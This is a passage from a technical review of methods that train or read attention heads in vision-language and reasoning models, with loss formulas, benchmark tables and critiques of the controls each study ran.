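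To find out when the heads use the image, Wang and colleagues replayed finished responses to 200 training questions. At each position, they compared the attention on an object's box with that on an equally large area of background. A preference of 0.5 means the head attends to both equally. The preference was about 0.75 at tokens that state a visual fact, such as an object's name or a count. It was 0.50 at the token that gives the final answer, presumably because the model has already stated the facts in its reasoning. They therefore supervise the heads where the model states visual facts and not at the final answer.

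The preference weakens as the reasoning goes on. On V* and TreeBench, it fell from 0.71 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.61 in the last tenth. Correct and incorrect responses showed the same decline, so it doesn't explain why the model gets some questions wrong. On V*, attention before the reasoning starts better distinguished correct from incorrect responses. At the end of the question, the top four heads gave the evidence more than its proportional share of attention in 80% of the cases the model answered correctly and 55% of those it got wrong.

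The image as a whole also loses attention as the text grows. Wang and colleagues tried to offset this in the frozen model by adding a bias to the four heads' scores for every visual token. Accuracy stayed between 73.9% and 74.2% at all three bias strengths. Since attending more to the whole image didn't help, they designed a loss that moves attention within the image.

### The log-odds loss

Suppose a head has a score zᵥ for each visual token v, and Z is the softmax denominator. Let G be the set of visual tokens in the object's box and B an equally large set of background tokens. The attention mass on G is then Σ exp(zᵥ)/Z, summed over the tokens in G, and the mass on B has the same form. The log-odds between the two are:

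s = log[(Σ_G exp(zᵥ)/Z) / (Σ_B exp(zᵥ)/Z)] = log Σ_G exp(zᵥ) − log Σ_B exp(zᵥ)

Both masses have the same denominator Z, so it cancels. Z is the only place where the scores of text tokens, attention sinks and the rest of the image enter the formula, so they have no direct effect on s. The logistic function σ turns s into the preference, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) = p(G) / (p(G) + p(B))

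loss = −log σ(s)

Here p(G) and p(B) are the shares of the head's visual attention on the evidence and the background. If they are 0.06 and 0.02, the evidence gets three times as much attention as the background, the preference is 0.75 and the loss is 0.288. If the preference rises to 0.86, the evidence gets about six times as much, and the loss falls to 0.151. The slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − σ(s)), so its magnitude falls from 0.25 to 0.14, and training pushes the head towards the evidence less strongly. Because the evidence and background sets are the same size, uniform attention gives a preference of 0.5 however big the box is.

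Because of this cancellation, a head can have a preference of 0.75 or higher even when a sink takes 99% of its attention and it passes on almost nothing from the image. A head can also reduce the loss by attending less to the chosen background, without attending more to the evidence. Like the rationale losses for text classifiers, this loss leaves out the value vectors.

### Training with and without the attention loss

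LHA trains the ten highest-ranked heads, which are in three layers, in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on 65 of the model's own correct responses, using the ordinary next-token loss plus the attention loss. Only 15 of these responses contain reasoning that names an annotated object or states its count in a way that matches the annotation, which leaves 44 tokens for the attention loss to supervise. For a phrase such as "the kite is blue", the attention loss applies at the token before "kite", because the model predicts "kite" from that position. The researchers capped the attention loss's gradient on the query and key matrices at a tenth the size of the next-token loss's gradient.

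The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model generates eight responses to each question. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. LHA adds the attention loss only to the correct responses.

The full method raised accuracy from 74.1% to 76.6%, but that gain includes the effects of ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each row below compares two training runs that differ only in the attention loss.

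| Where the attention loss differs | Without | With | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.7 | 76.1 | 1.4 (none given) |
| Fine-tuning, followed by the same ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 76.1 | 1.8 (0.5 to 2.9) |
| Reinforcement learning, after the same LHA fine-tuning | 75.7 | 76.6 | 0.9 (−0.5 to 2.2) |

The evidence is stronger for the fine-tuning stage than for adding the attention loss during reinforcement learning, where the interval includes zero. The intervals account for variation between questions but not between training runs, and the researchers trained each reinforcement-learning setting only once. Even two sets of answers sampled from the same trained model differ by about 1.1 points. A gain of almost two points from supervising 44 tokens is surprising. The most useful check would be to repeat the fine-tuning with other random seeds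 and other responses.

Training also shortened the reasoning. LHA's responses averaged 3,541 tokens, 24% fewer than the original model's. In the second row's comparison, responses were 20% shorter with the attention loss. Fewer of them hit the length limit, but this doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the model trained with the attention loss also got 43 more answers right in the 2,713 cases where both models finished. It may need less text because it finds the object sooner. Masking the evidence lengthened the original model's responses, which averaged 9,251 tokens, compared with 5,784 when another area was masked.

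Wang and colleagues also measured which part of the training moves attention. At the start of reinforcement learning, they computed each part's gradient on 12 groups of five responses and estimated how a small step along it would change s on eight other responses. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the gradient from the answer reward was about 18 times as large as the one from the attention loss, but nearly at right angles to the direction that raises s. In groups where every answer was right, the reward gave no gradient, because GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group. They estimated that a step along the attention loss gradient would raise s in all eight groups that contained a correct answer, while a step along the reward gradient would raise it in two.

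Over 50 steps of training, the heads' preference for the evidence rose from 0.760 to 0.860 with the attention loss and stayed at 0.761 without it. The rise is expected because the loss rewards that preference. The more informative result is that rewarding correct answers alone didn't increase it. But the model trained only on that reward scored just 0.9 points lower, so a large change in attention again came with a small change in accuracy.

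The researchers also adapted the method to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers directly. They used 30,000 training examples and supervised five heads, chosen separately for each example, at the position that predicts the answer. The average share of these heads' visual attention that fell on the evidence box rose from 0.19 to 0.56, compared with 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning. After both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, the one trained with the attention loss scored 53.0% and the other 50.5% (95% interval for the difference, 0.3 to 4.7). Both models are small and from the same family, and the main tests are all multiple-choice.

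Wang and colleagues did not train random heads with the same loss or train the selected heads to attend to the wrong boxes. Their ablation shows that the model needs the top heads, but the training results can't show whether those heads were the best ones to supervise.

### Supervising a layer's average attention

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attend to Evidence*, did test wrong boxes. During reinforcement learning, their method, EASE (Evidence-Anchored Spatial Attention), supervises the average attention of all the heads in one layer instead of selecting heads. That layer is about two-thirds of the way through the network.

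EASE turns each annotated box into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped map that is highest at the box's centre. Its horizontal and vertical standard deviations are a quarter of the box's width and height, which puts about 91% of the map's weight inside the box. If a question needs several boxes, each gets equal weight, whatever its size. The final target T mixes this map with 10% uniform attention over the whole image.

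The method then takes each head's attention over the visual tokens, rescales it to sum to 1, and averages it across the layer's heads. The penalty is the KL divergence from this average, P, to the target:

KL(P‖T) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v) / T(v))

This formula penalises attention where the target is low. It applies at up to 64 sampled tokens of each response, and only when the final answer is correct. Hu and colleagues used other AI models to mark the boxes in about 128,000 examples. Three students checked 1,000 of these examples and found that 95.3% of the boxes contained relevant evidence.

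The baseline is DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO, trained on the same data. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of perception, mathematics and logic.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

EASE beat DAPO on every benchmark with every model, by 2.5 to 3.1 points on average, but the gains depend on several design choices. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 81.8 with EASE and 79.6 with DAPO. Replacing EASE's Gaussian with a hard-edged box lowered the average to 79.3, applying the penalty to wrong answers too lowered it to 78.4, and supervising the final layer lowered it to 78.1. All three variants did worse than training with no attention penalty.

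Randomly placed boxes gave a score of 76.2, so the location of the target matters. A penalty that merely made attention more concentrated would not explain the improvement over DAPO. Shifting the boxes in half of the examples lowered the score only to 81.2, so moderate errors did little harm.

### Testing whether EASE changes what the model uses

Hu and colleagues also used 1,000 new examples to test whether the trained model relies more on the marked evidence. In the first test, they masked either the evidence or a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. In the second, they left the image unchanged but moved the response's attention in the supervised layer from the evidence to other visual tokens. As a control, they removed the same amount of attention from tokens outside the evidence. The table shows accuracy.

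| Condition | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence masked | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Another region masked | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Attention to evidence removed | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Other attention removed | 77.6 | 80.5 |

Masking the evidence lowered the EASE model's score by 65.2 points more than masking another region did, compared with 53.8 points for DAPO, so the EASE model's answers depend more on the marked region. The attention test comes closer to showing how the model uses that region. Removing attention to the evidence lowered EASE's score by 6.1 points more than the control did, compared with 2.8 points for DAPO. Training therefore increased the effect of the supervised layer's attention on the answers, which is better evidence that the model uses that attention than a more accurate attention map would be.

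Removing attention still has less than a tenth of the effect of masking, so most of the information must reach the answer through other layers, or through question tokens that picked it up before the response began. Hu and colleagues therefore don't treat the supervised layer as a full explanation of how the model uses the image.

### A replication without the gain

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with EASE to compare it with LHA. The trained model scored 73.6%, the same as their DAPO run and below the original model's 74.1%. The half-point drop is within the variation between two sets of sampled answers. It is harder to explain why EASE gave no improvement over DAPO.

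One possible reason is that the reinforcement learning wasn't working. DAPO improved the models in the original study by 5 to 9 points but didn't improve Qwen3.5-4B. That model already reasons at length, and the replication used only 1,810 questions, a tiny fraction of the original pool. The attention penalty may have little effect when the rest of the training isn't improving the model.

Response length may also matter. The original study capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while the EASE model in the replication averaged 5,316. When Wang and colleagues sampled 64 positions at random from each of their own training responses, 13.7% (about nine) fell on visual facts. If EASE's random sample was similar, most of the supervision would have pushed attention towards the evidence while the model was writing about something else.

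The replication must also have used a different layer, because EASE's rule selects layer 21 in a network with 32 layers, and layer 21 of Qwen3.5-4B has no ordinary attention. In the original study, supervising the layer halfway through the network instead of the one the rule selects lowered the score by 1.4 points, and the other alternatives lowered it by more.

The individual benchmarks are more favourable to EASE than the overall score. In the replication, EASE beat DAPO by 2.1 points on V* and 0.4 points on HR-Bench 4K, but lost by 1.7 points on TreeBench, which Hu and colleagues didn't use. In the original study, its gains for Qwen3-VL-4B were 2.7 points on V* and 1.4 points on HR-Bench 4K. The differences in the replication are small enough to be chance and don't contradict the original results, but they suggest that the gain depends on the model and the training setup. The replication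 is weak evidence that LHA selects better heads, because LHA also supervises different tokens and has a separate fine-tuning stage.

### Selected heads, random heads and looser targets

*Mind What Matters for Reasoning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with random heads. Its method, selective probability mass concentration (sPMC), uses a language model to extract phrases such as "man wearing green shirt" from a caption or reference answer, and an image model to mark the matching region. Training then raises the share of attention inside that region. The three vision methods differ at each of these steps.

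| Method | Heads | Tokens supervised | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHA | The ten that rank highest on annotated boxes | Those that predict a stated visual fact | More attention to the object than to an equal background |
| EASE | The average of one layer | Up to 64 sampled from a correct response | A Gaussian map centred on each box |
| sPMC | 3% to 15% of heads | The whole answer | More total attention inside the marked region |

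sPMC selects heads by two measures on a set of example images. A head must have high average pre-softmax scores for visual tokens and put a large share of its visual attention inside the marked region. The first measure is questionable because adding a constant to all of a head's scores leaves its attention unchanged, so a head could meet it without attending much to the image.

The researchers compared ways of choosing heads in Qwen3-VL-2B, which has 28 layers. Selecting heads from layers 17 to 28 worked best on all five measures they reported. Random heads from the same layers did 3.9 points worse on average, and training all heads did about 6% worse. Early-layer heads that passed the selection test did about 10 points worse, and selecting across all layers recovered roughly half of that loss.

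This is the most direct evidence that the choice of head matters in attention supervision, though it comes from one small vision-language model. It also shows that a head's score alone isn't enough to decide which heads to supervise, since early heads that passed the test did worse than randomly chosen late heads.

The method also leaves attention within the region free. The selected heads' scores are averaged and put through a softmax over the visual tokens, giving an attention share aᵥ for each token. The loss is:

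loss = −log Σ_R aᵥ

where R is the marked region. Suppose the region covers four visual tokens but the important detail fills just one. Giving that token 0.77 and each of the others 0.01 produces a total of 0.80, as does giving every token 0.20. Both have a loss of 0.22. A cross-entropy loss that asks attention to match the mask exactly gives 3.52 for the first pattern and 1.61 for the second, so it would draw attention away from the important detail.

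The next table shows average scores on four benchmarks after different kinds of training.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 71.4 |
| Ordinary next-token loss | 58.8 | 69.6 |
| Exact match to the mask | 53.7 | 61.9 |
| sPMC | 65.0 | 73.2 |

The evidence favours loose targets. Exact matching did much worse than no training, and EASE did worse with hard-edged boxes. LHA also adds up attention over the region without requiring an even spread. But fine-tuning on this data with the ordinary loss made both models worse too, so some of sPMC's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may come from limiting that damage. sPMC's gain over the untrained models is about 2 points.

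There is less evidence about which tokens to supervise. LHA selects tokens based on where its heads attend before training, but none of the three studies compared the results of training the same heads at different tokens.

### Training text models to attend to the right label

The closest text-only equivalent is training models to use worked examples in a prompt. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, gave models four labelled texts and had them label a fifth. Some heads, which they call induction heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels in the examples. They pass on information about those labels, so the model tends to choose the label these heads attend to most.

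Their method, Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), trains these heads to attend to the examples with the correct label. It selects heads afresh for each prompt. A head counts as an induction head if its attention mass on the labels exceeds k / (k + log n), where k is the number of examples and n is the length of the prompt. With four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.46. Heads below it get no loss. For the rest, the loss is:

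loss = A Σ_wrong αᵢ + B Σ_right (1 − αᵢ)

The αᵢ are the attention weights on the label tokens. The coefficient A penalises attention to wrong labels and starts at 0.5, and B rewards attention to right ones and starts at 1. Suppose the fifth text is a positive review, and the prompt has two positive and two negative examples. A head that gives the positive labels 0.4 in total and the negative ones 0.3 has a loss of 0.15 + 1.6 = 1.75. Moving 0.2 of its attention from the negative labels to the positive ones lowers the loss to 1.45.

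The loss does not use the model's output. Training changes only the heads' query and key matrices, which determine where the heads attend. With 512 training examples per dataset, average accuracy on eight classification datasets rose from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 50.1% to 67.7% in GPT2-XL. The gains are good evidence that attention in these heads affects the answer, because training could produce them only by changing attention.

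The evidence for selecting heads is less consistent. ABFT normally adjusts A during training to keep the number of induction heads stable. Because this adjustment depends on the head filter, a fair test of the filter compares versions of ABFT without the adjustment.

| Model | Untrained | With head filter | Without head filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 67.6 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
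| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.6 | 73.4 | 73.5 |

The filter mattered a lot in Llama but hardly at all in the other two models. Cho and colleagues suggest that training every head as an induction head disrupts other functions the task needs. They did not compare the selected heads with random ones.

ABFT is also narrower than ordinary fine-tuning, which supervises the model's outputs. On the datasets used for training, a compressed version of Llama 3 8B reached 72.5% accuracy with ABFT and 78.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. On other datasets, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 64.3% with ABFT and to 61.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. ABFT took less than half the time.

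Output training also moved attention towards the correct labels, even though its loss has no term for attention. In GPT2-XL, averaging the parameters of the two trained models produced a model that still performed well, which suggests that both methods found similar solutions. But the trained models also did well when no example had the correct label, even though their induction heads were almost inactive in that case. Some information from the examples must have reached the answer by another route, which Cho and colleagues could not identify.

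The method needs a fixed set of labels, so it doesn't extend directly to open-ended reasoning. Its "correct" cues are the labels that match the answer, so no annotator has to mark them.

### Choosing heads without annotations

In *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) chose 30 heads and trained only their query, key, value and output matrices, using the ordinary next-token loss. This method, Selective Head Fine-Tuning, doesn't supervise attention, so it helps separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of an attention loss.

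They chose the heads by tracking how strongly each head's output favoured each answer option, A to D, while the model wrote its chain of thought. For each step, they turned these preferences into probabilities and computed the entropy, which is high when the options are nearly equal. Four equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39, while 0.97 for one option and 0.01 for each of the others gives 0.17. They called heads with consistently high entropy wavering heads and those with consistently low entropy steadfast heads. They used 40 example problems and no marked cues to select the heads.

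The table shows accuracy after training different sets of heads.

| Heads trained | LLaMA-2-7B, CoT-Collection | LLaMA-2-7B, ARC | Qwen3-8B, CoT-Collection | Qwen3-8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 71.0 |
| 30 wavering | 69.6 | 59.0 | 84.9 | 80.0 |
| 30 steadfast | 65.9 | 48.0 | 82.2 | 77.0 |
| 30 random | 66.4 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 79.3 |
| Whole model | 70.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 79.0 |

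In LLaMA-2-7B, three randomly chosen sets of heads averaged 66.2% on CoT-Collection, and none matched the wavering heads on any benchmark. In Qwen3-8B, random heads did almost as well as wavering heads. Most of the Qwen gain therefore came from training almost any 30 heads, but without the random sets it would have looked like strong support for the selection method.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues argue that high-entropy heads are easier to train because they don't yet strongly favor one answer. A simpler possibility is that many of these heads play no part in choosing an option letter. A head that adds little to any letter's score also gives the options nearly equal probabilities, so its entropy is high.

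### Annotated reasoning steps in text

Few studies seem to have trained selected heads in text-only models to attend to annotated reasoning steps, and the closest ones each lack part of this design. *EASE-TTT* (2026), which is unrelated to EASE, adapts a model to a long document just before it answers a question. It uses a KL loss to move attention towards passages that the method has selected as evidence. Training on the same passages with the ordinary next-token loss was less effective, so the benefit didn't come simply from seeing them again. Supervising a middle layer worked best. The targets are passages in the document, not steps in the model's reasoning.

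*OISD* (2026) supervises a text model's attention during reasoning without annotated targets. It trains an earlier layer to attend more like the model's final layer when a response receives a relatively high reward, and less like it when the reward is low. If the final layer attends to irrelevant text in a response that happens to be correct, the earlier layer learns to do the same.

Other studies label reasoning steps but use the labels only to find heads. CREST, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, then steers those heads' outputs in a frozen model. *ATTNPO* (2026) had three language models label each step as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. It used these labels to find heads that attend mainly to the essential steps while the model writes its final answer, then used those heads to guide reinforcement learning.

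## Reinforcement learning that uses attention to decide which steps to reward

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer, which doesn't show which earlier steps earned the reward. Some recent methods use the attention weights from a finished response to decide which steps to reinforce more. Unlike LHA and EASE, which train heads to attend to an annotated target during reinforcement learning, these methods set no target for attention. They treat a step that received a lot of attention as one the model used, so they seem to depend on attention faithfully showing the model's reasoning.

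### One reward for every token

In GRPO, which LHA also uses, a response's credit depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the formula for this credit, called the advantage:

A = (R − R̄) / (std(R) + ε)

Here R is the response's reward (1 or 0), R̄ and std(R) are the group's average and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant. If two of four responses are right, R̄ and std(R) are both 0.5, so A is about 1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones.

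Every token in a response gets the same credit. As *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, this reinforces filler as much as the one good step that made a response succeed. It also penalises all the sound steps in a long solution with a single slip.

Most of the attention-based methods multiply A by a factor γ that varies within the response. The final answer still determines whether the credit is positive or negative. *AnchorCredit* (2026) extends the idea to outputs with several parts that a program can check separately. It uses the attention from each part to choose which reasoning sentences get that part's credit.

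### Shortening reasoning with Key-Focus Heads

Nie, Ding and colleagues designed *ATTNPO* to stop reasoning models from writing more than they need to. To find suitable attention heads, they took 300 mathematics questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answers correctly at least seven times out of eight. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the steps of one correct response to each question. The three models' labels agreed moderately (Krippendorff's α of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers then discarded the disputed ones.

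They avoided hard questions because a failed attempt at one can look redundant but still help the model find the solution. So the labels come from the problems where redundancy is easiest to judge. They also told the three models to mark a check as redundant if the result was already correct, which is only clear in hindsight.

Each head then gets a score for each step s:

S(s) = (1/|s|) Σ_{m∈F} Σ_{n∈s} α(m→n)

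F is the final solution, which the model writes after its reasoning, and α(m→n) is the attention weight from solution token m to step token n. The score is the total attention from the solution to the step, averaged over the step's tokens. The best head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored the necessary step above the redundant one in 95% of pairs, while most heads did no better than chance. Nie and colleagues call the successful heads Key-Focus Heads and use the average score of the top three.

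To check the scores on harder problems, they removed 30% of the steps from correct reasoning and had the model write a new solution. Removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring ones hardly affected it. This is evidence that higher-scoring steps are more useful, though they may simply be the ones that state results.

During training, shorter correct responses earn a higher reward, so a correct but long response can have a negative advantage. *ATTNPO* compares each step's score with a baseline:

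baseline = p² × |F| / |o|

Here p is the share of the group's responses that are correct, and |F| and |o| are the lengths of the solution and the whole response. If a correct response has a positive advantage, steps below the baseline get only a fraction of it. For the smaller model, that fraction is γ = p² × S / baseline. If the advantage is negative, steps above the baseline get no penalty, and the rest get the full penalty.

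Suppose half the responses in the group are correct and the solution makes up a tenth of the response. The baseline is then 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. In a response with a positive advantage, a step that scores 0.05 keeps its full credit, while a step that scores 0.01 keeps 0.25 × 0.01 / 0.025 = 0.1 of its credit.

The table shows accuracy on nine benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The middle column shows results with the same length reward but without attention.

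| Benchmark | Original model | Length reward only | ATTNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.8 (1,085) | 87.2 (604) | 87.0 (393) |
| MATH-500 | 82.1 (5,534) | 85.8 (1,915) | 86.0 (1,318) |
| AMC23 | 65.9 (7,893) | 79.1 (3,349) | 77.8 (2,638) |
| OlympiadBench | 49.3 (9,034) | 56.9 (4,270) | 57.1 (3,133) |
| AIME 2024 | 28.1 (12,339) | 37.3 (7,024) | 37.7 (5,713) |
| AIME 2025 | 22.8 (12,143) | 26.6 (7,117) | 25.4 (5,488) |
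| LiveCodeBench | 25.3 (10,809) | 28.6 (9,077) | 30.4 (7,567) |
| GPQA | 33.3 (8,304) | 39.2 (5,880) | 36.4 (3,358) |
| MMLU | 41.7 (1,872) | 48.4 (1,228) | 50.6 (603) |

On the six mathematics benchmarks, *ATTNPO* raised average accuracy by 7.3 points over the original model, but the length reward alone raised it by 7.7. Adding the attention scores made responses 23% shorter than with the length reward alone. In a 7-billion-parameter model, responses were 31% shorter and accuracy was 0.6 points lower.

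Nie and colleagues varied how many top heads they used but didn't try random heads or shuffle the scores among a response's steps. Their procedure always starts a new step at phrases such as "Wait", and these phrases became much rarer during training. A much simpler rule that reduces the credit of every step starting with "Wait" might shorten responses about as well, without using attention.

### Preplan and anchor tokens

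Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, use attention to improve accuracy and need no labels. They sort heads by how far back they look on average, and call the lowest 30% local and the highest 30% global. They average the attention weights within each group and compute two measures:

WAADₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ × min(t − s, 10)

FAIₛ = average of αₜₛ over tokens t that come 10 to 100 places after s

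The windowed average attention distance (WAAD) measures how far back token t attends in the local heads, counting any distance above 10 as 10. Future attention influence (FAI) measures how much attention token s receives from later tokens in the global heads.

This short chain of reasoning is adapted from one of the paper's examples: "Half of 40 is 20. So Aaron has 25. Siobhan has 2 fewer than Aaron, so she has 25 − 2 = 23." The weights below are invented, on the assumption that the local heads divide their attention between the previous token and tokens at least 10 places back.

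| Token | Weight on previous token | Weight 10 or more places back | WAAD | FAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First full stop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| "So" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.01 |
| "Aaron" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| "has" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| "25" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.06 |

"So" is a preplan token because it attends to tokens far back in the text before the new step begins. "25" is an anchor because tokens in the later subtraction attend to it. In real responses, 53% of FAI peaks came at or just after a WAAD peak, compared with 37% expected by chance.

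One version of the method multiplies the advantage by 1.5 at the 40% of tokens where WAAD changes most from one token to the next. In the example, WAAD falls by 3.6 after "So" and rises by 3.6 after the full stop. Both tokens qualify because the formula ignores the sign of the change. Another version applies the same factor to the 40% of tokens with the highest FAI. The coupled version starts from these anchors, but if an anchor such as "25" mostly follows from the words just before it, the method moves part of its bonus to the preplan token. Moving half the bonus would give "So" and "25" a factor of 1.25 each.

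Li and colleagues compared the coupled version with versions that gave the same bonus to random tokens or to the tokens where the model was most uncertain. The table shows accuracy.

| Test | GRPO | Random tokens | Uncertain tokens | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 63.1 |
| CrossThinkQA (mixed questions), Qwen3-4B | 48.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 50.1 |
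| Five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), Qwen3-4B | 83.9 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 93.5 |

On ZebraLogic, giving the bonus to random tokens produced 5.4 points of the 9.6-point gain. A 50% bonus on 40% of the tokens raises the average credit by 20%, which may act like a higher learning rate. *VAttnPO* (2026), a related method based on attention to images, avoids this problem by keeping each response's average credit unchanged. On the mathematics benchmarks, giving the bonus to random tokens made almost no difference, so the choice of tokens matters there.

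The choice of heads also matters. With Qwen3-4B, measuring WAAD and FAI over all heads instead of the local and global groups gave 36.5% on mathematics, slightly below ordinary GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, giving the bonus to the lowest-ranked 40% of tokens lowered accuracy to 32.5%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether high-FAI tokens influence what follows. They replaced a token with another likely one and let the model continue. Replacing a high-FAI token left less overlap in content words between the new text and the original (0.53) than replacing a low-FAI token (0.63). In one example, changing "how much" to "how long" made the model solve a different problem, while changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" had no further effect. Such replacements differ in meaning as well as in attention, so they don't show that the attention weights produced the effect.

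### Tracing attention to the answer

A largely overlapping team argues that single attention weights are not enough, because much attention goes to text that never affects the answer. FlowTracer, introduced by Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, follows attention through several steps. Each token i gets a value h for how much of its influence can reach the answer:

h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k)

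Wᵢₖ is the average attention that a later token k gives to token i, and h is 1 at the answer. If the answer gives 0.1 of its attention to step A and 0.5 to step B, and B gives 0.4 to A, then h(A) = 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. The method uses these values to discard dead ends and estimate how much of the flow from question to answer passes through each token. The top 40% of tokens get a factor of 1.5.

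Among the methods that read attention directly, the one by Dong and colleagues has the best causal check. On school mathematics problems, they blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model write its response again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked high-flow tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked low-flow tokens.

With short responses, FlowTracer scored 39.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B and 43.4% with Qwen3-8B, each only 0.2 points above the coupled method. With longer responses, its lead with Qwen3-4B was 1.3 points.

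Most of the gain came from structural tokens such as punctuation and line breaks. Rewarding only high-flow structural tokens gave 38.8%, compared with 37.6% for high-flow content words and 37.1% for GRPO. A full stop can hold information about the sentence it ends, so the model may well use it in later computation. But a full stop is also a point where the text can continue in many ways, and extra credit there could help for that reason alone. Giving the bonus to punctuation regardless of attention would help to separate these explanations.

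The size of the flow was also less useful than its ranking. Accuracy fell to 28.7% when Dong and colleagues scaled each token's credit by its flow. It fell to 33.3% when they instead raised the factor for the top 40% from 1.5 to 2.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer needs

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) suppresses attention to the reasoning and tests which parts it must restore for the model to give the correct answer, rather than assuming that attention weights show which parts matter.

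The method adds a mask to the attention scores of the reasoning tokens and leaves the question's scores alone. The mask starts at −0.4, which the method scales to −4, so each reasoning token's weight shrinks to about 2% of its size before the softmax rescales the weights. With the model frozen, 200 steps of optimisation then adjust the mask to minimise:

loss = −(1/N) Σₙ log P(yₙ | reasoning, earlier answer tokens, mask)

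The yₙ are the N tokens of the answer. The optimisation should restore attention to a reasoning token if the answer depends on it, but the mask can stay in place if the model can answer from the question alone. This tests which tokens are enough to recover the answer, so if two sentences state the same result, restoring attention to either one may be enough.

The reward combines correctness with a score for how much attention the mask had to restore. The printed formula for this score divides the mask by its starting value and takes the average, which gives 1 if nothing was restored and 0 if everything was. The paper's explanation describes the reverse, so the formula is probably a misprint.

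Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with this reward and compared it with the same model trained on correctness alone.

| Measure | GSM8K, correctness only | GSM8K, AtManRL | MMLU, correctness only | MMLU, AtManRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of reasoning | 186.6 | 104.4 | 240.0 | 129.5 |
| Common function words | 28.8% | 21.6% | 38.5% | 37.5% |
| Numbers | 11.4% | 16.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
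| Accuracy with four attempts | 90.0% | 89.6% | 78.5% | 78.6% |

The reasoning became much shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Höth and colleagues label the new reward "faithfulness" in their formula, but they say it measures saliency, the effect of reasoning tokens on the answer. They consider saliency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they leave testing faithfulness to future work. They also didn't compare the new reward with a plain length reward, which cut responses by about half on its own in the *ATTNPO* experiments. The results therefore can't establish whether the answers came to depend more on the reasoning or the model just dropped filler.

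### From better accuracy to faithful attention

Higher accuracy doesn't show that attention was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. Suppose extra credit for the first tokens of each sentence helps training because those tokens determine what comes next. Any score that tends to pick those tokens will then raise accuracy, whether or not it is faithful. A faithful score could also fail to raise accuracy. If a model always does a certain addition correctly, its answer may depend on that addition, but more credit for it would teach the model little.

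Even a causal measure of a token's importance doesn't determine how much credit the token should get. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) estimates how sensitive the outcome is to each token and gives less weight to tokens with higher estimates. FlowTracer does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to the tokens it identifies as influential.

Controls can narrow down the explanation. Assigning credit at random tests whether larger updates are enough. Shuffling the scores among tokens of the same kind and in similar positions would test whether attention adds anything beyond those features. Using randomly chosen heads would test whether the choice of heads matters. To test faithfulness, researchers could compare attention with the effect of resampling each step, as in *Thought Anchors*. They could also train one model on the attention scores and another on the resampling scores,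 then see which does better. The table shows the closest controls each study ran.

| Study | Credit assigned without attention | Other heads or layers | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTNPO | Equal credit for all steps | Different numbers of top heads | Removed high- and low-scoring steps |
| Preplan and anchor | Random and uncertain tokens | All heads, other layers | Replaced high- and low-FAI tokens |
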